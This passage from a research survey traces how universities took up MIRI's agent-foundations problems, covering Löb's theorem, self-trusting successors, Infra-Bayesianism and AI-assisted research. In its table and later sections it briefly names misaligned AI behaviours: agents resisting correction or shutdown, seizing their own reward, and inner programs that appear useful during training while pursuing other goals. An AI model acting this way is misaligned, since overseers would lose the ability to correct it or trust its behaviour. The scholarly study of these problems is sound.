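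New students now have more support from the start. Chandler Smith, a research engineer, is leaving the Cooperative AI Foundation for a doctorate in engineering at Oxford, with a fellowship for work on cooperative AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile of Smith. The online series *AIXI Agent foundations* proposes making Hutter's theory the central framework for agent foundations. Its author, who is also preparing a thesis, aims to state AIXI's failings as an embedded agent precisely within that theory and expects that many of them can be repaired there.

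## Which problems were taken up, which were left, and who used the results

Doctoral students and established university groups took up only some of MIRI's questions. The table sorts the main problems from Soares and Fallenstein's agenda and from *Embedded Agency*. "Largely left" means a problem didn't become a main topic for FOCAL, for Halpern's group at Cornell, for Hutter's at ANU, or for the reinforcement learning theorists at Stanford and Alberta. Academics elsewhere may have worked on it.

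| Problem | Status | University work |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing when others predict or copy the agent | Adopted | FOCAL; Bell and colleagues |
| Cooperation between agents that read each other's code | Adopted, with older parallel work | FOCAL; Duclaux and colleagues |
| Uncertainty about mathematical facts | Adopted and parallel | Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer; Halpern and Pass |
| Agents that resist correction or being switched off | Adopted | Turner |
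| Agents that seize control of their own reward | Adopted | Everitt; Cohen |
| World models too small to include the truth | Parallel | Wen and colleagues; Lewandowski and colleagues |
| Learning about a world that contains the learner | Largely left | Leike solved a related problem with reflective oracles |
| Finding a goal's objects in a new picture of the world | Largely left | |
| Trust in a smarter successor | Largely left | Scattered papers |
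| Counterfactuals about mathematical facts | Largely left | Halpern and Pass take the answers as given |
| Subsystems with goals of their own | Largely left | |

MIRI also used ideas from universities. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns how good a situation is from the reward it gets there. If a faulty sensor reports a huge reward in one room, the agent has no other evidence about that room. Everitt and coauthors showed that an agent can learn correct values despite some corrupt feedback if it also gets evidence about the room from other places. Demski and Garrabrant used this result in discussing how to give an agent a goal it has no reason to tamper with.

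### Trust in a smarter successor

If an agent could predict everything its successor would do, the successor wouldn't be any smarter than the agent. An agent that builds a smarter successor therefore has to trust the successor's reasoning without predicting each of its actions.

Suppose an agent takes only actions that it has proved safe, and its successor will use the same system of logic. To approve the successor, the agent needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. Write □φ for "the system can prove φ". The agent then needs to prove that □φ implies φ for any statement φ about safety. But Löb's theorem is

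$$\Box(\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi) \rightarrow \Box\varphi,$$

so the system can prove that □φ implies φ only if it can already prove φ. The agent would have to prove for itself that each of the successor's actions was safe, which is the work it wanted to hand over. MIRI calls this the Löbian obstacle. Trusting a future self for no reason doesn't work either, because such an agent can put off a task forever, always expecting to do it later.

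*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers letting an agent act on a proof that a statement is provable, as well as on a proof of the statement itself, and finds that this doesn't remove the difficulty. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, finds the same difficulty in the standard logics of knowledge and belief, including one that builds on work by Halpern and Moses. In the most popular logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, and the agent knows that it knows it. If the agent can also consider sentences such as "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 3", it can derive any statement. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid this.

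Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took a more practical approach in 2015, using HOL, a logic for which proof-checking software exists. They assumed that *n* extremely large infinite sets exist, one inside another. A program can then approve a new version of itself, which can approve another, and so on for *n* layers. Each version can trust one layer fewer than the version before. Their example was an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file.

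An outside reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought this was the first general-purpose, computer-checked logic to support as many layers as the user wanted. The reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The main gap was that nobody had yet used the logic to build a self-updating program. Kumar led a follow-on project with money from the Future of Life Institute. Soares reported in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that progress was slow because HOL itself needed more development.

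Machine learning researchers have recently returned to the question because language models can now help improve AI systems. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a loop in which a gate accepts or rejects each proposed change to a system. A gate that accepts only changes it can prove to be improvements will miss infinitely many real improvements. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that if a system revises the procedure that selects its successors, developers must recheck their earlier guarantees. It lists keeping such guarantees over a long series of updates as an open question. Both papers cite MIRI's work.

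### Other problems that universities largely left

Counterfactuals about mathematical facts arise because a deterministic program can do only one thing. If it takes the left path, then "it takes the right path" contradicts a mathematical fact about the program, and the usual theories of cause and effect don't cover such cases. Adding a little uncertainty may not help. Suppose the agent would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It would expect going right to end badly, because a damaged agent does many things badly, so it would go left even if the right path were better. A full theory would also have to settle which other programs, such as a copy in another programming language, would act differently if this one did.

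An agent that learns about a world containing itself should consider only worlds that could contain it. Solomonoff's theory of induction covers every computable environment. Soares and Fallenstein asked which smaller set of environments should replace that one, and what would count as a simple hypothesis within the smaller set. The agent also has to connect its goals to whatever it learns. Suppose its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, and diamond is defined as a certain arrangement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model of physics that isn't written in terms of atoms, it needs a way to identify diamond in the new model.

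Subsystems with goals of their own can appear by accident. An agent that searches a large enough space of programs for one that scores well may find one that is pursuing a goal. Whatever its goal is, that program has reason to appear useful during the search. Demski and Garrabrant asked how to run powerful searches without creating such a program.

### What academic reviewers objected to

The 2016 reviews are unusually direct evidence of what academics thought of MIRI's research problems. Open Philanthropy commissioned them while deciding how much money to give MIRI. Seven computer science professors, a graduate student, and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed four papers.

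The paper "Inductive Coherence" gives a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. A reviewer who was also studying decisions under computational limits was "quite enthusiastic about the general space" but saw no reason to focus on the properties in the paper. Another objection was the running time, which grows doubly exponentially. A calculation that takes 2 to the power 2^*n* steps needs about 10^308 of them when *n* = 10. The reviewer also suspected that someone who stopped the calculation early would have no general way to tell how far the estimate was from its final value. A second reviewer wanted to see natural examples where the method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods didn't.

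Another paper was about predicting the results of computations that take longer and longer to finish. One reviewer thought the existing theory of learning from delayed feedback would have been enough. The same reviewer thought that allowing unlimited computing power was close to self-defeating, because the question arose from a lack of computing power. Another reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

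Soares agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own, but defended the unusual set-up. The existing ideal theories of induction are uncomputable, so even a doubly exponential algorithm was progress. The standard method for combining forecasts also fails in one of the paper's examples, in which a single fair coin toss settles a whole run of answers. By the end of the run, the method is almost certain of whichever answer the coin gave. Soares added that MIRI chose problems partly because "they're often an awkward fit for academia", so it had predicted a lukewarm reception from academics.

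Open Philanthropy estimated that the work it reviewed was comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Soares thought the underlying disagreement was about how hard it would be to make such AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research could change what kind of AI came first.

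The foundation considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but gave it $500,000. It later renewed its support with $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy.

The reviewers read the papers separately, but Soares was interested in how the two methods didn't fit together. One respected logical relationships between statements, and the other learned from patterns in past answers. The attempt to combine them led to logical induction, which the outside reviewers didn't see because MIRI wanted to keep it confidential at the time. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer later built on logical induction, so the reviews of the two earlier papers were a poor guide to what a university group would adopt.

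### Why some problems were taken up

The availability of a formal model and a place to publish explains much of which problems academic groups took up. Game theory already had models of programs that read each other's code and of players who forget. Turner could state a worry about power as a theorem about Markov decision processes, and Bell and colleagues could test familiar learning algorithms on Newcomb's problem. Researchers studying counterfactuals about mathematical facts would first have to agree on a model for proving results. But trust in successors is a counterexample. Fallenstein and Kumar used an established logic, published at an established conference on theorem proving, and impressed their reviewer, yet their paper didn't start a comparable university program.

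Whether work continues seems to depend most on having a senior academic sponsor. Conitzer and Hutter each supervised several people on related questions for years. Bell and colleagues' paper grew partly out of a research camp, which shows that a single result doesn't need a professor's research program. The outside reviewer of the HOL work thought universities could train a few doctoral students a year with the right skills but mostly put those resources into more fashionable topics. A professor who wanted such students might have changed that.

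Outside money is a weaker explanation. Conitzer was publishing on related problems before FOCAL received its grants, and Halpern and Pass developed their main theory without safety funding. The Future of Life Institute's support for Kumar didn't remove the practical obstacles in HOL. Grants probably help a group grow once someone wants to lead it, but a group still has to find that person and a workable method by other means.

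Academic groups are also more likely to take up a problem if a result fits in one paper. The value of MIRI's two papers from 2016, for example, lay mostly in a conflict between them, which a reviewer asked to judge only one had little reason to notice. This effect is hard to test because papers are the main evidence that anyone took up a problem.

### Infra-Bayesianism as a test case

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses don't include the truth. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set it out in 2020 in a series of posts on online forums. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to every possible world and maximizes its average reward. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some probabilities unspecified and choose the policy with the best guaranteed value. If *f* is the reward, that value is

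$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{(\lambda,\,\mu,\,b)\,\in\,\Psi}\left(\lambda\, E_\mu[f] + b\right),$$

where Ψ is a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a probability distribution μ, a weight λ and a fixed amount *b*.

The fixed amount *b* keeps the agent consistent as it learns. Suppose a hypothesis gives a coin an even chance of heads and predicts a reward of 0.8 after tails. If the coin lands heads, a Bayesian agent ignores the 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent adds 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to *b*, then rescales its hypotheses. Without the added 0.4, a different hypothesis might become the worst case after the toss, and the agent could abandon a plan it had judged best beforehand.

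This theory closely resembles earlier academic work. Statisticians and philosophers have long represented uncertainty with sets of probabilities, and reinforcement learning researchers have studied planning for the worst case since at least 2005. But the first working infra-Bayesian agent didn't appear until 2026, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, a paper at a workshop of the Reinforcement Learning Conference. Fourteen of its 15 authors listed universities, including Purdue, MIT, Zurich and Buenos Aires. But SPAR, a mentorship program for AI safety research, organized the project and, with the nonprofit Kairos, provided all of its funding.

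One of its tests offers two options. The first pays 1 with a probability between 30% and 70%, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 40% and 80%. An opponent may change the probabilities every round, so past results don't reliably predict later ones. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the second option, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. If the first option's probability is 70% and the second's is 40%, the agent misses out on 0.3 a round, its worst case. An agent that always picks the first option can miss out on 0.5, when the probabilities are 30% and 80%. However, the Bayesian agents that did worse had started out certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. The authors acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second option.

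They also tried Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's probability *p* of taking only the opaque box, and has accuracy α. The average reward is then

$$10\left[(2\alpha-1)p + 1-\alpha\right] + (1-p),$$

which rises with *p* if α is above 0.55. The agent correctly took one box above that accuracy and two below it. But it already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. With no unspecified probabilities, the worst case is just the ordinary average. The agent succeeded because it compared whole policies, and a Bayesian agent that did the same would also have succeeded.

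The most informative test has two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 70% and 30%. In a risky world, the 70% option also has some chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the option with the highest expected reward. Regret is the expected reward an agent missed over a whole run.

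| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helped greatly when the Bayesian agent badly underestimated the danger, but it raised median regret about a hundredfold in mostly safe worlds. The agent has been tested only on tiny problems without long-term planning, and its regret still grows in proportion to time.

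Infra-Bayesianism fits the view that sponsors and paper-sized questions matter. Related formal models had existed for decades, but the theory was spread over long forum posts and had no university group behind it. SPAR provided a mentor, money and a question small enough for a workshop paper. The paper addresses a problem from the safety community, but its long list of university affiliations doesn't mean any of those universities' departments has taken up the subject.

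### Who used the results

Some researchers have done more than cite this work. The infra-Bayesian team tested its agent on versions of Death in Damascus and a coordination game from Bell and colleagues' paper. Philosophers have debated Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller example, and computer scientists at ETH Zurich answered a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. There is less evidence that the work is used in teaching. Abel and Herrmann's lecture slides cover the big world hypothesis, but that idea came from reinforcement learning, not agent foundations.

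Other papers cite the work without relying on its results. *The Self-Improvement Problem* discusses the Löbian obstacle as related work and describes its own technical tools as classical. Ahrenbach takes up MIRI's question about agents that trust their own conclusions, but the main theorem the paper uses is Löb's, from 1955.

Among AI companies, Anthropic has tested its models with the questions about Newcomb-like problems from Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues. This is real use by a developer, but it measures a model's views and doesn't put a decision theory or a form of program equilibrium into a product. None of the other uses described here involves a deployed system either. Deployment is a much fairer test for surrogate goals than for the work on HOL. Soares wrote that building practical AI out of theorem provers that reason about themselves was "in no way the goal" of that work, which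 aimed to encourage verification researchers to build tools for systems that change over time.

### Leaving the research to AI

One objection to working on these problems now is that AI systems could solve them later if they soon become better researchers than people. In 2023, Filan put a version of this objection to Oesterheld, suggesting that developers could build a very capable AI that does what people want, then ask it how to cooperate with other AI systems. Filan added that the AI would only need to do the research as well as people could.

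Oesterheld accepted much of this for well-defined technical problems, such as designing a better algorithm for finding good Nash equilibria in a three-player game, but thought many of the field's problems were more conceptual, so nobody could simply state them and wait for the correct answer. Soares and Fallenstein had similarly argued that before probability theory existed, it would have been hard to give a machine the task of "finding good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", because nobody could have defined it exactly.

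AI systems have since become very good at well-defined problems. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects a network with the least total weight. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they credited AI with the main ideas.

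The objection is now strong for much of the university work. For example, AI can answer precise questions like whether finding a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete. Researchers who expect to spend a year on such a proof should probably try a current model first.

These proofs are weaker evidence about AI's ability to do conceptual work, because people had stated the problems precisely before AI solved them. Duclaux and colleagues likewise wrote the definitions themselves and left most of the code to AI agents. A computer can check every line of such a proof, but not whether the definitions capture what matters about cooperation. AI may well become good at judging that too, though people will find it harder to tell when it has.

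Oesterheld also argued that skill at research doesn't guarantee good outcomes between agents. Two agents that could each prove difficult theorems would still end up at zero in the Traveler's Dilemma if each took the other's choice as given. Their developers could ask them to design a better way to play, but someone would have to notice the problem and ask before play began.
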